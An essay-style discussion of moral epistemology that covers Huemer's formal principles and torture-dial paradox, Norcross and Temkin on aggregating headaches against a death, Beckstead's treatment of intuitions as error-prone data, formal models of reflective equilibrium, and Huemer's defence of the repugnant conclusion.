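Abstract principles have a weakness of their own, which Huemer calls overgeneralisation. People tend to judge a general claim by typical cases, or by cases that come easily to mind, and overlook the exceptions. His example is the plausible claim that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. The claim fails when two assassins, Lefty and Righty, both fire at an informant called Stoolie. Lefty's bullet arrives first and causes the death, but if Lefty hadn't fired, Righty's bullet would have killed Stoolie anyway.

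Once people hear the example, they readily give up the general claim. Philosophers have often had this experience, so Huemer thinks we should suspect that most generalisations have undiscovered counterexamples. He considers principles of middling generality the least reliable. "Adultery is wrong" is specific enough for emotion and culture to distort our judgment of it, and general enough to have exceptions that we overlook. We can weaken it to "adultery is wrong in typical cases", but then we can't tell from the principle which cases are untypical.

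Huemer thinks formal principles avoid both problems. Besides transitivity, his examples include the following:

- If two things are exactly alike in every non-evaluative respect, they are morally alike.
- Two acts are permissible together if the first is permissible and the second is permissible given the first.
- If we can turn one state of affairs into another by adding something valuable, without creating anything bad or removing or reducing any value, then the new state is better.

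Few people have strong feelings about these claims, and nobody seems to gain by believing them. Huemer also thinks we accept them because we seem to see why they must be true, given what permissibility is or what it is for one thing to be better than another, and not because we have surveyed typical cases. He uses principles of this kind elsewhere to defend the repugnant conclusion, so principles that look uncontroversial can have controversial consequences.

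### Insight or stubbornness?

Huemer cites people's reactions to apparent counterexamples as evidence that formal principles rest on insight. Nobody finds the story of Lefty and Righty paradoxical, but when the philosopher Stuart Rachels proposed counterexamples to transitivity, many people called them paradoxes instead of simply giving up the principle.

This reaction might show only that people are very attached to the principle. Huemer's own example from mathematics suggests this. The axiom that every description picks out a set seems to follow from what a set is, and its counterexample is so surprising that it is called Russell's paradox. Mathematicians still gave up the axiom. So a principle can be false even if it seems to follow from the nature of something and its counterexample seems paradoxical.

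Formal principles can be overgeneralisations too. One principle on Huemer's 2008 list, that two acts are wrong together whenever each of them is wrong, is false as he words it there. Sam's bomb is a counterexample, as Huemer in effect recognised a year later when he explained why the principle needs the words "given that one does X". (The 2008 paper uses the corrected wording elsewhere, but a later summary by Huemer repeats the short version.) Few people would call Sam's case a paradox. They add the missing condition, much as they give up the claim about causes after hearing about the assassins.

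The corrected principle has better support than people's reluctance to abandon it. Mary can turn both dials only by turning dial 1 and turning dial 2. If it is wrong to turn dial 1, and still wrong to turn dial 2 once she has done so, it is hard to see how she could turn both without acting wrongly. This explains why the principle should hold, and someone who denies the principle has to say where the explanation fails.

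### Denying that two wrong acts make a wrong pair

A defender of the ban might say that the principle fails in Mary's case. The moral philosopher Douglas Portmore makes a general claim that could support this. In a comment quoted in *Ethics without Act-Sequences* (2009), he argues that we judge sequences of acts as well as single acts, and that we can't work out a sequence's moral status just by combining the statuses of its acts. He also thinks we can fulfil some duties only through a sequence. Giving to charity is a natural example. Perhaps no single refusal to give is wrong, but it is wrong never to give.

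That example seems to threaten Huemer's principle about permissible acts, but the condition "given that" can again protect it. Someone who has refused every earlier request may not be permitted to refuse the last one. A defender of the ban can't use this reply in Mary's case, because turning dial 2 seems wrong even given that she has turned dial 1. So Portmore's general point allows a pair of acts to differ in status from its members, but doesn't explain why it should differ here.

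Another option is to say there is no such act as turning both dials, only two separate acts that are both wrong. Huemer replies that whether some behaviour is permissible can't depend on whether we count it as one action or two. He compares this with Galileo's argument against Aristotle, who thought heavier things fall faster. If a musket ball and a cannon ball tied together are one object, that object is heavier and should fall faster than the cannon ball alone. If they are two objects, the musket ball should slow the cannon ball down. But how fast they fall can't depend on how we count them.

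A defender of the ban could answer that with two dials, Mary puts extra current through each prisoner as a means of helping the other, whereas a single dial that lowered both currents would use nobody. This is a fair point, but suppose Mary joins the two dials with a bar, so that one push turns both. The same currents then flow for the same reasons, and most people would surely let her push the bar. It would be odd to forbid her to do the same thing by turning the dials separately.

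### Does the other act change whether a harm is forbidden?

It seems more promising to say that turning dial 2 is no longer a forbidden harm when Mary has also turned dial 1. Huemer considers several versions of this reply. One is that Mary isn't increasing B's torture, because his pain falls overall. Huemer responds with the case of Jane, who finds a malfunctioning torture machine whose current is steadily falling and sadistically turns it up to offset part of the fall. Her victim's pain still decreases, but Jane plainly wrongs him, because it would have decreased more without her. Another version is that Mary is compensating A for the harm she did him. But someone who has stolen $100 from one person may not steal $50 from another to repay the first.

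The defender might instead exempt from the ban any act that belongs to a set that benefits everyone. Huemer thinks this is ad hoc, and argues against it with another case. Suppose prisoners A and B both start at pain level 3. Turning dial 1 moves A to 4 and B to 1, and then turning dial 2 moves both to 2. If Mary arrives to find A at 4 and B at 1 because another guard has injured A, deontologists would presumably forbid her to turn dial 2, since that would torture B to help A. But suppose Mary has lost her memory and doesn't know whether she or the other guard injured A. Huemer finds it implausible that she must investigate this before she may turn dial 2.

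In his final version, Mary turns dial 1, leaves her job, and ten years later meets the same two prisoners in another prison, where she turns dial 2. He expects deontologists to condemn both acts, and asks why shortening the delay to one second should make a difference.

These cases show that the exemption can't depend only on adding up gains and losses over a lifetime. But history often affects what we may do to people. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the biggest problem with deontology the aggregation problem*, describes a version with money, in which one computer program takes $1 from A and gives B $2, and another does the reverse. If B has just gained from a theft, he may not have a right to keep all the money. Taking some of it back for A looks more like restitution than a second theft. Huemer's claim that B's earlier relief doesn't weaken his right against torture is more plausible,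 because nobody has to return relief from pain.

The defender could also appeal to what Mary is planning. Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, asks whether it is permissible to bake a pie because it is permissible to bake a pumpkin pie, or the other way round. According to maximalism, a less complete option is permissible because it is part of some fuller option that is permissible. If turning both dials is permissible, then turning dial 1 is permissible as part of that plan. This gives the defender a reason to treat Mary's case differently from the one with a ten-year gap, in which she never chose a plan that would help both prisoners.

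Once Mary has turned dial 1, all that remains is to harm B for A's benefit, which the ban seems to forbid. The ban's defender has to say that she is still permitted to complete the plan. That seems reasonable, since A has already suffered his part of an arrangement that helps them both, and B has already had his benefit. But Huemer stipulates that Mary would turn each dial whether or not she turned the other. On this reply, then, she would probably be acting wrongly, while someone who turned both dials as parts of a single plan would be permitted to do the same thing. Deontologists who think intentions affect whether an act is permissible may accept that, but others will find it a serious objection.

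### Consent, and newer versions of the case

The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Mary needs the prisoners' consent. We have no right to vaccinate someone who refuses, even if he admits that the vaccination would do him more good than harm. Huemer, in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club*, answers that nobody needs a torture victim's permission to turn down the current. Mary therefore needs no consent to reduce both prisoners' pain, but on common deontological views she needs it to increase one prisoner's pain to benefit the other.

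Each prisoner might agree to more current on condition that Mary also turns the other dial, which would make everything she does permissible. But they might not agree, and Huemer compares them to a robbery victim who would rather be punched than shot but consents to neither. Each prisoner may consent only to the turn that helps him most. If Mary needs consent for each turn, she is then not permitted to turn either dial, although both prisoners would prefer that she turn both.

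*Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?* divides the harms between two people. Each can inflict one unit of pain on one victim to spare the other two units, with the victims' roles reversed between the two acts, but only if you press a button. Pressing it leaves both victims better off. But if each act is wrong, pressing the button only enables two wrong acts, which is normally wrong. A reader replied with a case in which either of two groups boycotting a restaurant alone would make conditions for hens worse, but both boycotting together would force it to change its eggs. A consequentialist would want to enable both boycotts, though each alone is harmful. Like Huemer's principle, the argument must be corrected to require that each act be wrong even given the other. It also depends on a claim about complicity, which is a substantive moral principle and so lacks the special protection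 that Huemer claims for formal ones.

A related argument involves only one act. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* discusses Kacper Kowalczyk's paper "People in Suitcases", which adapts the footbridge case. Pushing one person off a bridge will stop a train from killing two others, but all three are in suitcases and nobody knows who is where. If each person is equally likely to be in any suitcase, pushing reduces everyone's chance of death from two thirds to one third. So everyone has reason to want the push, even though it kills one person to save two.

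These arguments all rely on a judgement that isn't formal. Huemer's relies on the verdict that Mary may turn both dials, and the suitcase argument relies on something like the principle that we may do what improves everyone's prospects. Both are plausible, but they are evaluations. The formal principle only shows that we can't accept the verdict about Mary while holding that each turn is wrong whatever else she does. Someone who is very confident in the ban could still reject the verdict.

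Huemer himself hasn't been fully persuaded. The post about the two perpetrators describes him as a deontologist with no good solution to his own paradox. Huemer writes that on some days he sympathizes with utilitarianism, until he remembers cases such as the doctor who kills a healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others. So even someone who gives formal principles special weight can find it hard to give up a verdict about a case.

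### Does revising morality require moral realism?

Huemer thinks only some accounts of what morality is allow revision on this scale. He accepts moral realism, which holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. On this view, a bias leads us away from the truth, as an optical illusion does. If morality were just the norms of our society, as cultural relativists believe, we could at most make those norms consistent. If it depended on each person's own attitudes, most people would end up near common-sense morality, because their attitudes favour it. Moral nihilists reject common-sense morality and every alternative to it.

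Huemer applies this to famine relief in a later summary. Subjectivists think that a person's attitudes make moral claims true for that person. He says they should therefore hold that conspicuousness obviously does matter, because it affects those attitudes.

That seems too quick, because people also have attitudes about their attitudes. Someone who learns that she cares more about a child because she can see him may disapprove of this and want to care equally about children she can't see. A subjectivist can count that disapproval as part of the person's morality and revise the rest to fit, but can't say that her original attitude would still have been mistaken if no amount of reflection had led her to disapprove of it. Realism allows for that possibility, which matters when judging a slaveholder whose attitudes are entirely consistent.

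Some philosophers would question whether reliability is the right test. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* distinguishes intuitions that predict something from intuitions that express which norms a person finds compelling. Unlike a beginner's, a chess grandmaster's feeling that white is winning is good evidence, because years of wins and losses have trained it. But someone who finds the repugnant conclusion unacceptable may not be predicting anything. On this view, it would be a category mistake to object that they have had no practice with vast populations.

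The same words can express either kind of intuition. "It seems wrong to push the man off the footbridge" may mean that the case probably differs from the switch case in some deeper way that the speaker can't yet identify. Evidence like Greene's can undermine that belief. Or it may mean that the speaker is committed to not pushing, whether or not there is a deeper reason. The post says that such a commitment can't be called unreliable, but still rejects it because no deeper reason supports it. The post is more favorable to the principle that an option is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for no one. So someone can substantially revise common sense by choosing among commitments, without first accepting Huemer's realism.

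The post acknowledges that this distinction doesn't help realists, who treat finding a norm compelling as evidence that it is true. Huemer therefore has to show that his formal intuitions are reliable. Someone who treats them as commitments doesn't have to show this, but has less to say to people who don't share them. A person who is committed to the modest ban, and accepts that Mary isn't allowed to turn the dials, may have made no mistake that the other side could point out.

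## Headaches against a death: verdicts as data with errors

Most people believe that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death. Transitivity, the formal principle Huemer defends, conflicts with this verdict once we add some modest judgements about lesser harms.

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) imagines a vast number of people with fairly minor headaches, which will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. Consequentialists can forbid the killing only if the death would be worse than the headaches.

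### From a death to a headache in small steps

A mildly sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, but few people would think one sprain worse than billions of headaches. So enough headaches can be worse than a sprain. In the same way, enough sprains can be worse than a broken ankle, and Norcross thinks we can continue upwards until enough severe mutilations are worse than a death. One death is then less bad than a large number of mutilations, which are less bad than a larger number of some lesser injury, and so on down to a vast number of headaches. If "better than" is transitive, one death is less bad than all those headaches.

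We therefore have to give up the verdict about headaches, one of the steps, or transitivity. Someone who rejects a step will probably reject the one from death to mutilation, since death takes away everything a person has. Norcross asks whether anyone can seriously believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Rejecting a later step seems even less plausible to him, because some injury short of death would then have to be worse than any number of lesser injuries.

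In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) argues that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. The argument at least has a gap. Even if enough cases of any misfortune can outweigh some worse one, the chain of worsening misfortunes might never reach death, just as the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 keeps rising without ever reaching 1. But this is little help to someone who accepts every step on a short list of actual injuries.

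### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin, developing an example by Stuart Rachels, keeps the verdict and the steps but gives up transitivity. In his version all the harm falls on one person, so the puzzle doesn't depend on adding up harms to different people. He imagines a series of extremely long lives, all worth living overall. Life A contains two years of excruciating torture, and life B contains four years of torture that is almost as intense. In each later life the pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long, so each life seems worse than the one before. The series ends with life Y, whose only pain is a mild hangnail. If "better than" is transitive, A is better than Y. Yet two years of torture seem worse than a hangnail, however long the hangnail lasts.

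Norcross doubts that we can trust the comparison of A with Y. After 24 doublings the hangnail lasts more than 32 million years, which nobody can imagine. Two years is a large part of an ordinary life, but it is the same share of 32 million years as about 2.6 minutes is of eighty years. Temkin suggests that fewer steps might be enough, since we can get from red to violet in twelve small ones. The hangnail would then last 8,192 years. Norcross replies that Temkin needs steps so small that doubling the duration of a pain always outweighs the drop in its intensity, and that the colour example doesn't show how many such steps there are.

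Temkin explains his verdict with a scale of badness on which two years of torture scores 7 and a hangnail can never score more than 1. Norcross points out that this scale conflicts with the steps. If B is worse than A, B must score more than 7, C must score more than B, and so on, so the hangnail in Y must also score more than 7. Temkin could answer that no single scale covers all these comparisons, because duration matters most when two pains are similar and intensity matters most when they are very different. This position is coherent, but it makes the rankings circular.

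Norcross applies such a circle to a trolley driver who can press one of three buttons, causing one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. If he does nothing, all three will happen. Suppose the death is less bad than the broken legs, the broken legs are less bad than the headaches, and the headaches are less bad than the death. Then whichever button he presses, he should have pressed a different one.

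Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer seems to threaten transitivity too. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, and each increase in current is too small for him to feel. He gets $10,000 every time he moves up a setting, so he keeps moving up. At 1,000 he is in such pain that he would return all the money to go back to 0. Quinn concludes only that the man's preferences are intransitive, but if the man is just as comfortable after each step, then each step also makes him better off. Norcross denies that every step leaves him just as comfortable. The man is screaming at 1,000 but not at 0, so some of the increases must affect him even if he can't tell which.

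### Do people already reject the verdict?

Norcross would give up the verdict about headaches, and he argues that most of us are already committed to doing so. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience. Most people don't think the country is obliged to adopt it. Anyone who thinks it is must then consider limits of 40 and 30 miles per hour, and abolishing private cars.

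One difference is that nobody can identify the people who die because of a higher speed limit. Norcross answers with a case in which a governor learns that a handful of people have survived a disaster in New York. The governor could have them found, named and shot, or could drop a hydrogen bomb on the city and never learn who they were. The victims' anonymity does not make the bomb more acceptable.

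A better objection is that people who drive faster share both the risk and the benefit, while the person killed to cure headaches gets no benefit. Carlson also calls the analogy dubious. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses small risks instead. He claims it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would cause five deaths on average. But most people would run that risk to avoid a day-long headache. If so, a day of headaches for five million people is worse than the risks, and the risks are worse than one death. This argument again depends on transitivity, and it also assumes that a risk people would accept for themselves can stand in for a death imposed on somebody else, which many deontologists would deny.

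### Fitting a curve to unreliable data

We have to give up something that seems true here, so it would help to know how likely each judgement is to be wrong. Beckstead thinks the historical record shows that we probably make many moral mistakes, and he proposes treating intuitions the way a scientist treats measurements. He credits the economist Robin Hanson, who discussed similar points in 2002, with alerting him to the parallel.

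Suppose a scientist has measured one quantity at several values of another, with some error, and wants to predict further values. A complicated enough curve will pass through every point, but it will usually predict badly because it follows the errors as well as the real relationship, a mistake called overfitting. Always choosing the simplest curve and ignoring the data would be the opposite mistake, underfitting. To illustrate, Beckstead contrasts a straight line with a sixth-degree polynomial that fits every observation, and he calls the polynomial silly.

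He uses Bayesian reasoning to decide between the two. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability, which measures how plausible it is before the new data come in. The prior depends on background knowledge, on general standards such as a preference for simplicity, and on hunches. (His example of a hunch is that things that taste really bad aren't good for you.) The scientist then asks how probable the data would be if each hypothesis were true. When comparing two hypotheses, we can put this as a formula:

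new odds = prior odds × (probability of the data on one hypothesis ÷ probability of the data on the other)

The more error the scientist expects, the less the data should change the odds. If the measurements had no error, a curve that missed a single point would be wrong. If the instrument printed "6" whatever it measured, the scientist would have to rely entirely on the prior.

Beckstead says that in ethics, moral theories are the hypotheses and intuitions are the data. He means this literally, since he takes intuitions to be fallible evidence. He uses a mathematical example to answer the objection that moral philosophy, unlike science, doesn't depend on observation. Imagine people who can't prove that every differentiable function is continuous, but who have a test for continuity that fails 20% of the time. If they found a few apparent counterexamples, they would have to consider how often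 the test fails, and whether it always fails on the same kinds of function. Mathematics doesn't depend on observation either, but these people should clearly take account of error.

### When ten verdicts count as one

Beckstead uses two compasses to explain why correlated error matters. The first points north on average, but any single reading may be off by up to 90 degrees in either direction. Averaging enough readings will give you a good idea of where north is. The second compass is adjusted so that its needle hovers around a single reading from the first. It is still better than nothing, but taking more readings from it mostly just reproduces that original reading.

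Suppose, using invented numbers, that a simple moral theory starts with odds of 4 to 1 over a more complicated rival. Ten verdicts conflict with the simple theory and fit the rival. Each verdict is 60% reliable, so people would reach it with a probability of 0.6 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. A single verdict then multiplies the simple theory's odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

If the errors are independent, ten verdicts multiply the odds by two thirds ten times over. The odds fall to about 0.07 to 1, which makes the rival a favourite by about 14 to 1. But if all ten verdicts share one source of error, so that they are right or wrong together, the last nine add nothing. The odds fall only to about 2.7 to 1, and the simple theory is still ahead. In between, the result depends on how many independent sources the verdicts have:

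| Independent sources behind the ten verdicts | Odds for the simple theory |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.07 to 1 |

The result also depends on how reliable each source is. At 90% reliability, a single source would reduce the odds to about 0.44 to 1. Correlation protects the simple theory only when the verdicts are also fairly unreliable.

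Beckstead uses this reasoning to answer the common complaint that a theory can't be more plausible than its least plausible implication. If our only evidence were one verdict that is 60% reliable, we should give at most 40% credence to any theory that contradicts it. But other evidence for the theory is also evidence against the verdict. In the example with a single source, the simple theory ends up with a probability of about 73%, so the verdicts against it have a probability of about 27%.

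Critics of utilitarianism can easily produce more cases like the one about headaches by substituting toothaches for headaches or torture for death. They may then say that the theory misses a whole section of the curve and not just a few points. Beckstead replies that if one mistake lies behind all these verdicts, many of them are not much worse for the theory than a few. He describes one mistake that could produce them, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In studies, people often respond in much the same way to a harm when it becomes ten or even a hundred times larger. If we can't feel the difference between a million headaches and ten billion, our reaction will stay the same however many headaches we add.

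Correlation affects the chain of steps differently, because the chain's conclusion depends on every step being true. Suppose each of the 24 steps in Temkin's series has a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is only about 62%. If the steps are either all right or all wrong, it is 98%. So someone who wants to keep the verdict about headaches can reasonably say that a long chain of very plausible steps may contain a false one, even if nobody can find it. This reply is weaker if all the steps rest on the same thought, that a slightly milder harm is worse when there is much more of it.

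### What Beckstead's argument favours

Beckstead argues that we should give less weight to fit with intuition and more to prior plausibility. He doesn't claim that principles should override cases, and he counts intuitions about general principles among the fallible data. This agrees with Rawls, who held that people have considered judgements at every level of generality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out. Transitivity seems obvious to most people, but on Beckstead's view that impression is one more piece of data.

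He thinks philosophers often reject a good theory because of one kind of counterexample. He has seen them reject the utilitarian account of value mainly because of the case that weighs headaches against a death, and hedonism about well-being mainly because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they wanted. He compares this to rejecting a curve that fits the broad pattern because it misses a few points. Several different kinds of counterexample would be much stronger evidence against a theory.

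Beckstead's advice will take people in different directions. Someone who values simplicity and is torn between rule consequentialism and a list of duties like Ross's may move towards rule consequentialism. But if someone's background theory makes it more likely that there are several basic duties than just one, they should rely more on that theory, and may end up further from utilitarianism. Beckstead doesn't claim to know how far anyone should move.

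It is also hard to say what belongs in the prior. Beckstead includes "basic hunches" about which moral theories are true, and these look very much like intuitions about principles. Suppose a utilitarian puts the appeal of adding up harms into the prior and treats the verdict about headaches as data. Expecting more error then helps utilitarianism, but it helps the critic if the verdict goes into the prior and the appeal of adding up harms is treated as data. To use the argument fairly, we need a reason to think that a hunch doesn't share the faults of the intuitions it is supposed to correct.

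### When a counterexample is strong

Beckstead accepts that one counterexample can sometimes be enough to reject a theory that does well elsewhere. This is most likely when the theory's authors never intended the implication, when they had not considered cases of that kind, and when people have firm opinions about the case or one very like it.

His example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Hell One, some people suffer greatly. Hell Two contains the same people with the same suffering, plus many others who suffer slightly less. Average utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by its average well-being, implies that Hell Two is better. For instance, if ten people have lives at −100, adding a thousand people with lives at −90 raises the average to about −90. But adding a thousand people in torment obviously makes things worse.

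Beckstead thinks averaging attracts people because they believe that quality matters more than quantity, and that they formed this belief while thinking of good lives. The two Hells show them that they hadn't understood what they were accepting. As in Nye's use of the two drowning children, thinking about a case makes the principle itself look worse.

The verdict about headaches seems weaker by these standards. Anyone who adds up harms already knows that many small ones can outweigh a large one. People have firm opinions about headaches and about deaths, but no experience of comparing ten billion headaches with one death.

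### Is a simple moral theory more likely to be true?

Beckstead notes that Temkin and Thomas Nagel are both deeply sceptical of simplicity as a standard in moral philosophy. He doesn't try to answer them, saying that his main arguments don't depend much on simplicity. But anyone who uses the standard against verdicts needs to defend it. A scientist who picks a simple curve can test it against new measurements, while in ethics the only new measurements are more intuitions. And if Ross is right that several basic things matter, a theory with one principle is too simple to fit the data.

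One argument for simplicity doesn't assume that the truth is simple. A complicated curve can fit the noise in data more closely, so a simple curve may predict better even when the real relationship is complicated. Similarly, a moral theory with a special clause for every verdict will preserve whatever biases produced those verdicts. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a principle like Unger's rule about changing a trolley's speed and direction. But the argument shows at most that a simpler theory may serve us better given how little we know, which is a weaker claim than saying the theory is true.

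It also applies mainly to cases like those we already have. If a child grows about six centimetres a year between the ages of four and ten, a simple straight line fits the child's heights very well, but the same line predicts a height of over three metres at forty. The line fails because growth changes outside the range of the data.

Moral theories can fail in the same way. Suppose one rule assigns one unit of badness to each headache and a million to a death, and adds the units up. A second rule assigns the same values to a single headache and a death, but its total for headaches approaches 500,000 units without reaching it. (For example, the total for n headaches could be 500,000 × (1 − e^(−n/500,000)).) For a thousand headaches, the totals are 1,000 and about 999, so we couldn't tell the rules apart using ordinary verdicts. For ten billion headaches, the first rule's total equals 10,000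 deaths, while the second's equals about half a death.

Simplicity favours adding, but we can fairly ask why that should settle how bad ten billion headaches are. Norcross's reply to Temkin raises the same problem for both sides. If we can't trust our reaction to 32 million years of a hangnail, we can't use it to confirm a principle about such durations either. Most of the steps in Norcross's chain also involve enormous numbers. We may be sure that a thousand headaches are worse than one sprain, but to infer that a trillion headaches are worse than a billion sprains, we have to assume that the exchange rate stays the same at any scale, which is false if there is a ceiling.

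Simplicity aside, there is still a reason to prefer adding. On the rule with a ceiling, a woman's headache matters less when billions of strangers also have headaches, although it hurts her just as much. Many people will find this as hard to believe as the conclusion about death. Someone who accepts it at least knows what they are giving up, and can keep both transitivity and the verdict by rejecting one of the steps.

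### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Beckstead's method and reflective equilibrium both weigh verdicts against theories, and neither has a standard set of weights. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a model that forces its users to choose some. A topic in the model is a fixed set of sentences, together with the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures:

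- Account is how closely the theory's implications match her commitments. She loses points for commitments that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and for implications that she doesn't accept.
- Systematicity is higher when the theory has fewer principles and more implications.
- Faithfulness is how well she preserves the commitments she started with. She loses points for dropping or denying them, but not for adding new ones.

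The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to one:

score = (weight A × account) + (weight S × systematicity) + (weight F × faithfulness)

The person begins with her initial commitments and picks the theory that gives the best score. She then holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the best score, and alternates like this until nothing changes.

In one of the worked examples, sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. Someone starts by accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5, which can't all be true. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, she ends up with sentence 1 as her only principle. She keeps 3, 4 and 5, gives up 2, and comes to reject 6 because sentence 1 rules it out. If she instead starts by accepting 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, a theory based on sentence 1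 and one based on sentence 2 score equally well, and she adopts one of them at random.

Beisbart and colleagues also ran the process from 500 random starting points. In 95% of the runs it reached the best available score, and in three quarters of those the final theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and 65%. So the model can match the traditional description of reflective equilibrium and usually improves on its starting point, at least when there are only seven sentences and their negations.

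Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative because it merely tidies up the opinions people already have. In the model, whether this is true depends on the weight given to faithfulness, and Beisbart and colleagues conclude that much of the debate has been premature.

The model doesn't account for correlated error, however. Faithfulness depends on how many initial commitments a person abandons, so ten versions of the verdict about headaches count as ten reasons to keep it. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats all commitments as equally firm, and say it would be easy to add separate weights. But Beckstead's compass shows that separate weights wouldn't be enough, because how much a verdict should count may depend on which others come from the same source.

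Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants on sets of 12 to 18 sentences. All four versions were good at removing inconsistencies, but relatively few runs ended with a theory that matched the person's commitments exactly. Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about how well any version performs, because the results depended so much on the weights and the starting conditions. Their *Summary* adds that in two of the variants, the best-scoring state keeps every initial commitment if faithfulness has more weight than account. If account has more weight, the best-scoring state always has a theory that matches the final commitments exactly, whatever initial commitments the person must abandon. In these variants, a small change in the weights can therefore determine whether someone may give up any verdict.

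Real disputes are also much larger than these examples. A reconstruction of one of Thomson's papers on the trolley problem has 25 sentences, and checking every possible set of commitments at each adjustment would mean considering about 850 billion sets.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model to study communities. They set it up so that every individual would reach an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult to get a whole community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

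## The repugnant conclusion: when to accept an unwelcome implication

According to the verdict about headaches, no number of small harms can outweigh a death. Many people similarly think that a large population with wonderful lives is better than any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit showed that some very plausible principles imply the opposite. They imply that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living.

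Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. Much work in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, has tried to avoid it. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) argues that we should accept it.

### From world A to world Z

Huemer assumes that numbers can represent levels of well-being. At zero, it makes no difference to a person whether they go on living or cease to exist, and any level above zero makes life worth living. He compares three imaginary worlds that are equally good in other respects, such as justice and knowledge:

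| World | Who lives there | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

The step from A to A+ relies on what Huemer calls the Benign Addition Principle. Under this principle, if we make everyone in a world better off and add new people with lives worth living, the resulting world is better. In A+, each of the original million people gains one unit of welfare, and the 99 million new people have welfare slightly above zero.

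The step from A+ to Z relies on a principle called Non-anti-egalitarianism. Under this principle, if two worlds contain the same people and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of well-being, that world is better. Z is therefore better than A+, because the total rises from 200 to 300 million, the average rises from 2 to 3, and everyone ends up at the same level. People can accept the principle without valuing equality, since it excludes only the view that equality is bad, which almost no one holds.

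Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, so by transitivity Z is better than A. Huemer points out that this argument works whenever Z has even a slightly higher total than A, because we can then construct a suitable A+. He therefore also defends the Total Utility Principle, on which the better world is always the one with the higher total.

Parfit's own argument was slightly different. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains, it added people without affecting anyone else, and assumed only that extra worthwhile lives can't make an outcome worse. Someone could answer that the two worlds aren't fully comparable, so the larger one isn't better than A, worse than A, or equally good. Huemer gives everyone in A an extra unit to make this answer less plausible.

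Huemer supports Benign Addition with a more general principle, Modal Pareto, according to which one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer it out of self-interest. The original million prefer A+ because they are better off there, and the newcomers would rather live at welfare level 1 than not live at all. Some philosophers refuse to count the newcomers' preference, since nobody is worse off for never having existed. He replies that A+ is still better for everyone who exists in both worlds.

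The problem remains even if we reject utilitarianism. As *Population ethics and conflict-of-value imprecision* points out, the argument concerns worlds that differ only in well-being, so it affects any moral view on which well-being matters when other things are equal.

### Reasons to distrust the verdict

Huemer thinks that we would probably judge Z to be worse than A even if Z were better. When we compare the two worlds, we tend to imagine living in each, and we would rather live in A. But this comparison leaves out the 99 million people who exist only in Z. The dispute is about whether their numbers matter, so the comparison can't settle it.

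The scope insensitivity that may explain the verdict about headaches could also affect our verdict about A and Z. If our feelings barely respond to large numbers, they will depend mostly on the average quality of life in each population and hardly at all on its size, whether or not size matters morally.

A related mistake is to underestimate how small quantities build up. Huemer imagines taking a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick and folding it in half fifty times. He expects most people to guess that the result would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. People are also more willing to wear seat belts when told the risk of injury over a lifetime than when told the risk per trip.

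Finally, it is hard to imagine a life that is only just worth living. We may picture a life at −1 when we mean to picture one at 2. If we imagine a lifetime of constant mild pleasure, we may think of how bored we would be. Some defenders of the conclusion, including the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, have suggested that even privileged people in rich societies typically have lives that are barely worth living. Many people find this hard to believe, but if it is true, Z would be much less bleak than it sounds.

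These explanations are undercutting defeaters, so they don't show that Z is better.

### Does the verdict survive correction?

We can test the explanation from large numbers by dividing every population by a million. A then contains one person at 100, A+ contains one person at 101 and 99 people at 1, and Z contains 100 people at 3. The derivation still works, and anyone can picture a hundred people. Someone who still thinks A is better can't be making a mistake about large numbers, while someone who becomes unsure has a reason to think that the large numbers were affecting their original verdict.

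To correct for imagining ourselves in A, Tännsjö proposes that we compare the certainty of living in Z with a small chance of living in A and otherwise ceasing to exist. This comparison would replace the question of which world we would rather live in. With Huemer's figures, the chance of living in A would be 1%. Many people would take the certain life at welfare level 3, at least if they believed it was really worth living. But their preference may show only what is prudent for one person, and a critic of the repugnant conclusion can deny that the value of a world is determined in the same way.

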